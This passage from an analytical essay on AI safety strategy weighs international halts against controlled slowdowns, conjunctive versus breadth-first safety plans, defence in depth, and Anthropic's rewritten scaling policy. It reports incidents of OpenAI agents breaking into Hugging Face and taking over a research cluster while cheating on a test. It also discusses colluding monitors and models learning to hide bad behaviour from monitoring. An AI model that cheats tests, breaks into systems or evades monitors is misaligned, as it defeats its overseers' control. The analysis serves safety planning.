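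Suppose people would need 50 years on average working without stronger AI, and 10 working with it. A halt has no risk of disaster from new AI, so its *d* is zero. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years, and I treat a deal with those odds as fragile. The other numbers are invented.

| | Fragile deal (50% chance of collapse in ten years) | Stable deal (10% chance) |
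|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 22% | 65% |
| **Climb with a 2% yearly rate of disaster** | 53% | 77% |
| **Climb with a 10% yearly rate of disaster** | 37% | 47% |

A halt is the better choice only when the deal is stable and continuing to build more capable AI is dangerous. *AI 2040* accepts nearly the same rule. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, it advises people to prefer a halt if they expect the deal to last and doubt that stronger AI would help much with safety. *AI 2040* expects that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade.

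Past arms agreements give some reason to expect that a pause on AI would be temporary. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Other dangers would also grow the longer a pause went on. A hidden project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might reach superintelligence after a decade or more, and training could come to need so little computing power that dangerous projects could use ordinary university computers.

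The model undervalues the climb in one way by treating a collapse as complete failure. If a deal ends after three years, researchers keep whatever they learned from stronger AI. But there are also many more chips by then. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that computing power under Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. A burst of progress that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

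One proposed deal between America and China would put new chips where their owners can't defend them. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. *A short summary* reports Larsen's view that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast progress has large benefits, verification is reliable and the destruction would really happen. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be only about 50%.

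In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader suggested dismantling the chip industry instead, including the factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that rebuilding it for a new race would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage in a world that had given up its other chips. Kokotajlo was less hopeful about raising human intelligence, and doubted that it could rise greatly across the whole population in less than 30 years. More intelligent people might also race faster.

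Supporters of a halt have a good point that it would demand less competence from officials. A rule against training new AI is simple, while Plan A needs officials to judge, for years, which methods are safe enough to allow. But both plans need the same first steps, since nobody can enforce either one without finding the chips and getting the two governments to agree. Most of the dispute can wait until then. The exception is whether to keep building data centres, which Plan A would use but which would become a liability under a halt.

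### What one company can do

A company can't sign a treaty with China, but it can use its lead over rivals to slow down. More drastically, it could stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it and put all its staff and processors into safety work that the rivals can use. Greenblatt and Larsen, who raise this option in their alignment roadmap, think it would be a believable warning to governments because the company would be giving up so much. But they think a chief executive would almost certainly refuse.

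Letting rivals pass delays the field no longer than spending the whole lead would, because the next company arrives at the same time either way. The case for letting them pass therefore depends on what they do with the leader's safety work. Suppose the leader has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it carries on, and the rival that would replace it has a 30% chance, or 10% if it adopts the leader's methods. Stepping aside then reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 75% likely to adopt them. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company may find it convenient to assume its rivals wouldn't adopt its methods. A company could test this assumption early by offering rivals a safety tool that takes little effort to adopt and seeing who installs it.

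Evidence can also delay AI development by persuading people who have the power to slow it down. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though it had carried on after a quieter warning in May. MIRI wanted to prepare policies that governments could build on after a serious but survivable disaster. But people tend to argue about what an incident means once it has happened.

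Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests settling that argument beforehand. According to Mowshowitz, Buterin wants optimists and pessimists to agree on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. If enough of these happened within a set period, both sides would become much more open to a pause. Optimists could accept this because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

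Governments could also begin with smaller measures. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that now uses half its processors for research would have to cut its research computing by 60%. He would also like chip tracking and whistleblower protections, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

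### The companies' proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

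A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Companies can calculate this cheaply and repeat it on the same text.

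Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if it were limited. The last objection is serious because rewarding a model for results can make it much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. A better limit would probably combine several measures, including tests of what models can do on long tasks, although companies could try to game those too.

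Developers face legal risks even for talking about limits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The suit is awkward because rivals that don't trust each other need such talks. A government limit should carry less of this risk, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

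### Whether a deal is possible, and who would run it

Many critics think neither government would sign a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that China may see no need for one. The plan assumes China will fear falling behind, but America's lead in AI models is only about eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead will be tempted to wait.

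Supporters also point out that what is politically possible can change quickly. Mowshowitz compares the plan to the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which would have seemed absurd a few months earlier. A slowdown may also require only a few people to change their minds, although a few people can also end it. In an interview summarised by Reed, a speaker estimates that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

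The critique's best objection is that Plan A doesn't explain how the two countries, having signed, would settle a disagreement about whether a training method is safe, though it explains in detail how each could see and destroy the other's data centres. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas the warning of dangerous AI might be a split vote among experts. A government could also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as its rival's economy depending on them more. The author who replied invited suggestions for a better procedure and argued that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. Perhaps it would, but a government is unlikely to give a rival the power to destroy much of its economy on those terms.

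Open research also helps secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that publishing all training code and algorithms would let them use about 38% of total AI progress, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. But the wider world would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of none. Outsiders could then check the officials' judgments, which seems quite valuable when those judgments could be fatal.

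Others fear the plan would concentrate power. The critique warns that governments could read almost anything people ask an AI, when businesses and politicians would be using AI for nearly everything. Ramez Naam calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian", though he considers the intentions behind them anti-authoritarian. The plan's proponents reply that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt, because under those alternatives fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. They would accept far more private use of AI. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research and leave companies to find their own ways to align AI.

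These answers show that the plan could work without mass surveillance, but not that governments would choose that version. One reader of the critique observed that any plan for governments to share power closely resembles one in which they keep it, and that governments would choose between the two. Privacy rules would therefore need to be enforced in the same way as the limits on training, with outside inspectors and penalties from the first day of the deal.

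### Signs that delay is working

The first sign of progress would be a count of AI chips that both the United States and China accept. If American and Chinese inspectors could separately account for nearly all the chips, either a halt or a controlled increase in AI capabilities would become possible. A successful shutdown test would be better evidence than a law authorising shutdowns. For example, officials could order a large data centre to stop training, and inspectors could confirm within hours that it had.

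Progress should also slow. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and a real slowdown would lengthen that to a year or more. The doubling time could mislead if companies kept their best models secret, so METR would need to test those as well. Chinese progress would also have to slow, because otherwise the American lead would shrink and the world would gain little time.

Companies would also give something up. They might keep a model's reasoning readable even though a less readable method is cheaper, or hold back a finished model until it passes an outside review. Finally, the safety work still needed, *W*, has to fall. If researchers still have the same 60 months of work left after a year of delay, the delay has postponed the danger without bringing them any closer to solving it. It may also have used up some of the political will needed for another delay.

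## Testing a plan against several futures

Delay does the most good if governments will cooperate, and cheap monitoring does the most good if they won't. Nobody knows which of these worlds is coming, so a planner needs some way to compare the two before choosing. One procedure has four steps:

1. List every condition the plan needs.
2. Estimate how likely each condition is, given that the earlier ones hold.
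3. Look for single causes that could make several parts of the plan fail together.
4. Score the plan against its rivals in each world that is likely enough to matter.

### Listing what has to go right

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) distinguishes depth-first plans from breadth-first ones. A depth-first plan follows one path to aligned superintelligence. It is conjunctive, because the condition for every step must hold. A breadth-first plan combines several actions, so that some still work if the conditions for others turn out to be false. It is disjunctive, because any one of several routes may be enough.

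Dickens's example of a depth-first plan is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dickens considered the best that any leading company had published. It sets out how Google DeepMind would handle AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dickens finds eight conditions in the plan, some of which fit it better than others.

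| Condition Dickens finds | Basis in the plan |
|---|---|
| **1. AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps** | An explicit assumption |
| **2. There is time to work out safeguards once stronger abilities appear** | Partial: the plan favours safeguards that Google can add quickly |
| **3. Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous** | Clear, mainly for misuse |
| **4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities that a model has** | Clear, mainly for misuse |
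| **5. The AI doing alignment research is aligned, or its faults are easy to spot, or it needn't be aligned** | Only if AI does much of the research |
| **6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable** | Only if AI does much of the research |
| **7. AI able to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat** | Only if AI does much of the research |
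| **8. AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment** | Only if AI does much of the research |

The last four conditions depend on Dickens's claim that the plan requires using AI to "bootstrap" alignment. Shah and colleagues instead describe automating alignment research as a way to speed it up where possible, not as their main aim. Their central method is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

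This method still relies on AI, so a version of condition 5 still applies. The plan also allows for runaway progress, in which AI research speeds itself up and leaves people very little time to react. Shah and colleagues accept that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work, in which case all four conditions apply again. Dickens's list therefore fairly describes the plan in a fast race, but not the whole plan.

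Dickens slightly misstates the first condition as progress at a relatively predictable pace. Shah and colleagues assume only that abilities won't leap while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could be extremely fast in calendar time and still fit that assumption, but it would not leave the time that condition 2 requires.

Dickens admits to leaving out many conditions, including how other developers behave, which matters a great deal in a race. Shah and colleagues note that other developers must protect their models too, because somebody who wants to misuse AI can switch to a less secure one. A planner who expected careless rivals would put their conduct near the top of the list. Shah and colleagues also leave new risks from superintelligence for later work.

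### Estimating the conditions

If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need to be about 98.7% likely. If the plan is read as requiring only the first four conditions, the same 90% estimates give it about a 66% chance of success.

In practice, conditions are rarely independent. A company that is good at judging which abilities are dangerous is probably also good at testing for them. If it has a 90% chance of judging correctly, and a 97% chance of testing correctly when it has, the chance of both is about 87%, compared with 81% for two independent conditions at 90%. With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all of them hold is 43% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 20%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if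 they always do. The 43% therefore illustrates the risk of relying on a long list of conditions and is not a forecast.

A single condition on the list, such as "AI can align its successors," can also require several steps to succeed. One reader of Dickens's essay described the future after handoff as a series of AI systems, each of which has to align the next. If each step is 95% reliable, all ten steps in a series of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time, so a planner should count them as ten conditions when estimating the odds.

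A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of holding is much less likely to work than a plan with eight conditions at 90% each, so plans should be compared by the chance that all their conditions hold. Dickens concedes this in a footnote, but interprets the work of Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its verified slowdown between the United States and China at 3–15%.

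Dickens also writes that the whole plan fails if any condition fails. This is too strict, because a condition can fail by a little or a lot. Google might be a week short of the time it needs, or two years short. For each condition, a planner should write down what would still work without it. If nothing would, that condition needs a backup first.

### When one cause defeats every route

Backups help less than they appear to if they share a weakness. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. But suppose a single cause, such as theft of the model, defeats all three 30% of the time. If each route still works half the time overall, it must work about 71% of the time when that cause is absent, and the chance that at least one works falls to about 68%.

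In general, with *n* routes that each work with probability *p*, and a common cause that strikes with probability *c*,

chance that at least one works = (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*/(1 − *c*))ⁿ].

If every route shares the same weakness, the chance of success can't exceed 1 − *c*, which is 70% here, however many routes a planner adds. A fourth 50% route with that weakness would raise the chance by only about one percentage point. A route with only a 20% chance of working but no exposure to the common cause would add six points. Cutting the probability of the common cause from 30% to 20% would add ten.

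A planner with three similar safeguards should usually look for a different kind, even if it seems weak. A reader of Dickens's essay suggested paying people to write stories in which AI behaves well and giving those stories extra weight in training. The reader didn't expect much effect, but the idea is cheap and doesn't interfere with anything else. It might still share a weakness with other training methods, since a scheming model could learn to imitate the good characters.

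Combining safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) checks seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, because the value of combining them depends on how much their failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The company tries to train the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. In case that fails, it also treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Dickens welcomes this small amount of breadth and would like more within each part of the plan.

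The two lines of defence can still fail together. If the AI systems that do the monitoring are also misaligned, they may not report what they detect, so Shah and colleagues want any safety case that relies on monitoring to hold up even if the systems collude. They also warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, and monitoring would then fail along with training. They suggest keeping the team that attacks the safeguards separate from the team that builds them, so that the two teams don't share blind spots.

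A sudden jump in ability could defeat both lines before anyone had adjusted them. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company should mostly plan for gradual progress, but wants at least a rough plan in case that assumption fails. He thinks the current plan for that case is to push a big red alarm button. The company has to decide in advance who may push it and what happens next, since there will be little time and strong pressure not to push it.

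In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes what such a button might involve in a hypothetical project run by the US government. Technical staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause. Staff would report on a fixed schedule, after each specified increase in the scale of training, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when a warning about its agents never reached the leaders who later let the tests resume.

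The same project would keep checking whether alignment was proving too hard. If deception and cheating persisted as models grew, its leaders should raise their estimate of the difficulty and be ready to give up on building AGI quickly. Nobody yet knows how to align the system, and this check protects against that common cause of failure, which no extra safeguard can fix.

### Comparing plans across worlds

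Even a plan with good backups may be a poor choice for the world that arrives. The table below compares three plans: P develops cheap monitoring that any company would install, Q prepares research and inspection tools for a long pause, and R makes it harder to steal models. The scores are invented and show how many percentage points each plan would take off the risk of catastrophe in each of three worlds. The last two columns average the scores using different odds for the worlds, with the odds listed in the same order as the worlds.

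| Plan | No lead | Months of lead | Negotiated slowdown | Average at 50/35/15 | Average at 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P: cheap monitoring** | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4.55 | 4.90 |
| **Q: tools for a long pause** | 0 | 8 | 15 | 5.05 | 3.90 |
| **R: better security** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.65 | 4.50 |

Q is best with the first set of odds and P with the second, although no world's odds differ by more than ten percentage points between the two sets. If the middle world stays at 35%, P and Q tie when the slowdown has a 12.5% chance. *AI 2040* gives a range of 3–15%, which includes that figure, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably disagree about which plan to fund.

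R comes second both times. Where P and Q tie, R is less than a tenth of a point behind them, and its worst score in any world is 4 points, compared with 1 for P and 0 for Q. A planner who doesn't trust the odds could reasonably choose R and lose little on average.

Another cautious rule favours Q over R. It picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same world. Q's largest gap is 6 points, R's is 9 and P's is 14. Anyone who picks a plan for being "robust" should say which rule they used. For catastrophic risk, the average should usually come first, because a point of risk reduction is worth the same in every world once the odds are taken into account. When the odds are guesses, comparing worst cases is a sensible way to break a near-tie.

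A funder could also split the money between P and Q. If half the money buys half the benefit, the split averages 4.80 with the first odds and 4.40 with the second, close to R's averages. Splitting the money also lets each team concentrate on the world it understands best.

The table treats the odds as fixed, but some plans, such as a campaign for a treaty, can change them. A planner should therefore add a column for each plan's effect on the odds and be suspicious of large numbers in it.

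The broadest published plan Dickens found is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in which Barnett and Scher consider four courses the world might take and rate each one's risk of four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and locking in a bad political order. An international halt gets a low rating for every danger except lock-in, which gets a medium. An American national project to win the race gets a high rating for everything except misuse. Continuing with light regulation gets a high rating for loss of control and misuse, and a medium for the other two. The fourth course, in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, gets a high rating for war, a low for misuse, and a medium for the other two.

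Those ratings are the judgments of two people who already favoured a halt, and they measure how dangerous each world would be, not how likely it is. The lists of research questions are more useful to someone stuck in a world they didn't choose. Barnett and Scher ask, for example, how a national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous, and what might turn mutual threats into an agreement. Dickens would like governments to require companies to write a separate plan for each scenario on a list, such as different speeds of progress.

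### Which timelines to favour

A planner needs to estimate both how likely each possible world is and how much good their work would do there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second quantity leverage and compares it across worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

People who favour planning for the world where AI arrives earliest point out that few others will have time to help, so each person already working on the problem can make more difference. They also know roughly what that world looks like, because the companies, technology and politicians will mostly be the ones we have now. If AI arrives later, they can change direction, whereas somebody who prepared for 2045 can't recover the lost time if it arrives in 2027.

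People who favour later worlds reply that work there may achieve more. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds much of AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. Researchers would understand the problem better, and slower progress would give institutions more warning. Some work, such as building a research field or negotiating a treaty, needs many steps in sequence and can't be finished in a year even with extra money.

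Safety work may do more good in a later world with a 50% chance of catastrophe than in an early one with a 95% chance, because the logistic curve is steepest near even odds.

Forethought adds a consideration that both camps tend to miss. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Forethought estimates that this future would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the 2035 world would be worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045. These figures come from a rough research note and depend heavily on political judgments, so someone less worried about China would rate the 2045 world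 higher.

People who agree about the odds can still have reason to focus on different futures. Suppose the 2027 world has a 50% chance and the 2035 world 35%, and the future is worth 1 in the first and 1.4 in the second. A researcher who can start today might reduce the risk by 1.5 points in the 2027 world and 1 point in the 2035 world. Multiplying probability, value and risk reduction gives scores of 0.75 and 0.49, so the researcher should work on the 2027 world. A funder who would struggle to spend money well within a year might manage 0.8 points and 1 point, for scores of 0.40 and 0.49, and so should work on the 2035 world.

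Forethought reaches much the same conclusion. It thinks work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated within two to ten years, with direct work best suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. Forecasts have moved earlier since Forethought published this in January 2026. That is a reason to plan more for short timelines, though a stronger one for people who can act immediately than for a first-year student.

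Long projects can still be worth doing when timelines shorten. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished, the project keeps 80% of its expected value, and an unusually good one might still beat every quick alternative. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even unfinished theory could help, because future AI systems might turn it into practical methods, and the judgment of today's researchers would help people give those systems better instructions. This depends on AI being able to develop someone else's unfinished idea, and the agents that abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours give some reason to doubt that it can.

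### A plan or a playbook

This comparison assumes there is a plan to test. After OpenAI published its approach to alignment in 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote a response on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. They disagreed with using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, as OpenAI proposed, but strongly approved of OpenAI for publishing a plan. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, and suggested a branching plan if there were crucial uncertainties.

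Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a plan. In Karnofsky's view, people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things, as when starting a company. Karnofsky thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding a takeover anyway, so people can try many measures and do more of whatever works. The four main measures are alignment research, standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. A little success with any of them should help a little, and great success with one might be enough even if the others go badly.

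The third is the most contested, because a company that joins the race to make it safer may also speed it up. Karnofsky called it the trickiest of the four and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. A playbook also hides how its measures depend on each other. Good alignment research doesn't protect anyone from a thief who steals a model and removes its safeguards, and standards are of little use if no company has a method that meets them. If success needs several measures at once, the playbook is a conjunctive plan, and its owners should estimate the chance that all of those measures succeed together.

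The argument resumed in 2026, when Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan, objected to the common claim that every company's plan is to have AI do its "alignment homework". Shah compared using AI for research to hiring: a manager who recruits good people for a project doesn't thereby make recruitment the plan. Kokotajlo replied that these recruits would come in ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as anyone else, and that some of them would help select the next recruits. One bad choice could therefore spread through the whole organisation. The failures would be correlated, because copies share the same faults and different people mostly don't. Shah answered that large organisations already manage enormous workforces of imperfect people, and that developers have many more ways to control an AI than employers have to control their staff.

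Shah also doubts that it makes sense to "have a plan" in the sense AI safety researchers mean. The alternative is to forecast AI abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. A critic offered to bet at ten to one that projects like the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had an early high-level roadmap. Shah replied that by that standard DeepMind's paper was a roadmap too.

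Another critic asked more specifically for an estimate of how likely amplified oversight is to fail, and for an account of what the company would do if it did and whether it would then be too late to seek a pause. The paper describes the method at length but includes none of this. Shah pointed out that ordinary plans rarely do, and guessed that the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, had no section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked. The critic replied that everyone knew the world would then go back to a nuclear arms race. Nobody outside Google DeepMind knows what the company would do without amplified oversight.

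The critic has the stronger argument. Even without a detailed plan for reaching superintelligence, a company can name its most important method, the evidence that would show the method isn't working, and what it would do next. That might take a page, and it would let outsiders judge whether the company should go ahead. Shah is right that nobody can write such a detailed plan, and that a team that keeps updating its forecasts may do better than one that follows an old plan.

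### How the 2024 plan fared

There is one real plan whose assumptions people can now check. In April 2026, Chan (2026), in *Have we already lost?*, reconstructed the plan that Chan and many colleagues had been following two years earlier. It had three steps:

1. Gain time, preferably through voluntary commitments and "red lines" that would trigger a pause. Winning the race by many months was a distant second choice.
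2. Build AI that could double or triple the productivity of research, and keep it aligned or under control with whatever methods worked at that level.
3. Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

Chan also lists the plan's main assumptions. The verdicts below combine Chan's own evidence with events since April.

| Assumption in 2024 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
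| **Nobody could halt AI development soon** | Held | There is still no international agreement to stop |
| **Companies would accept commitments that could force a pause** | Failed | Chan now thinks voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold |
| **People couldn't solve alignment in time without AI's help** | Held so far | Ambitious research programmes have mostly not paid off, and forecasts have moved earlier |
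| **Rough methods could get useful work out of fairly weak AI** | Mostly held | The methods lasted longer than some expected, but models broke into real systems in July |
| **People could specify the problems well enough for AI to work on them** | Unsettled | Agents do well when researchers supply a score and badly when they don't |

A reader objected that this was the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field. That limits the test, since other groups had deliberately kept different plans going. But the people who held this plan did carry it out, putting a great deal of effort into Anthropic, testing models for dangerous abilities, and practical alignment methods, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failures.

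The plan also depended on conditions it didn't list. Chan describes AI governance after the 2024 American election as playing "on hard mode", because the new administration reversed earlier policies, openly opposed "AI safety" and antagonised allies whose help an international agreement would need. Faster progress also left less time for every step of the plan. Each of these changes weakened several parts of the plan at once, though neither was a flaw in a particular safety method. A search in 2024 for common causes of failure might have found both.

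Other developments were better than Chan expected. In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with rivals that had far more computing power, but Chan now counts its models among the best. That makes the plan's second choice for gaining time, a long lead by a careful company, look more plausible. Government safety institutes and most company safety teams still exist, and the American public remains sceptical of AI, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use. Chan does not think the field has already lost.

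So losing one important condition didn't end the plan, partly because it had a second way to gain time. But that backup depends on a single company. Chan estimates that Anthropic now employs a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so if the company is wrong about a crucial question, much of the field may be wrong too. Some readers thought this estimate was exaggerated, and one found it plausible for technical research but not for policy. Even if it is true only of technical research, one organisation's mistakes could undermine the second and third steps of the plan.

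Evidence about the second step changes quickly. In April, Chan found it reassuring that nobody had seen models deliberately sabotage the companies that built them. Three months later, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters while trying to cheat on a test. The assumption may still hold, but a planner who checked it in the spring would have needed to check it again by August.

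The third step is the least tested. Chan thinks it received the least effort in 2024, when many people hoped to improvise once capable AI arrived. Capable AI is now here, but it still does badly at the open-ended research this step requires.

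## How company safety standards changed under competition

The 2024 plan relied on AI companies to make commitments that could force them to pause. The most influential was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first framework of its kind when the company released it in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. That promise was already weaker in the old wording than many people believed, and the new wording is weaker still.

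### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's original policy required it to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such capable models would need.

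In an early statement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, Anthropic said its scaling policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if development gets ahead of the safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company wouldn't "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

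But a footnote contained an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless "clearly bad actor" who was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version was much broader: Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if any other developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. So sixteen months before the rewrite, an ordinary careless competitor could already release Anthropic from its promise.

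Anthropic also relaxed some requirements as they began to constrain it. In October 2024, it disclosed in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 that same month. It argued that the danger at that level comes mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model add little to it. That is plausible for biological weapons, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company narrows a security requirement just as it takes effect.

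### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

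The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that passing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but governments were focused on competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. RAND had described SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a problem it expected.

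If one developer pauses alone, the next-fastest developer sets the pace. That developer may not be the least careful one, so the claim that the least careful developer sets the pace is too strong as a general rule. If the next-fastest developer is about as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic could lose its position by pausing without the world becoming much more dangerous. The argument against pausing alone is much stronger if the company in second place is careless, but Anthropic's policy doesn't identify that company.

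In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, says the main reason was instead that the old policy was distorting the company's work. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

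The best argument for the change is that a rule that punishes a company for an honest finding makes honest findings less likely. The same incentive makes some earlier findings harder to trust. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

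Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. He thinks some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity, and that as long as the evidence was ambiguous, many people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing to raise the alarm might someday be the best option, but doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

### What Anthropic still promises

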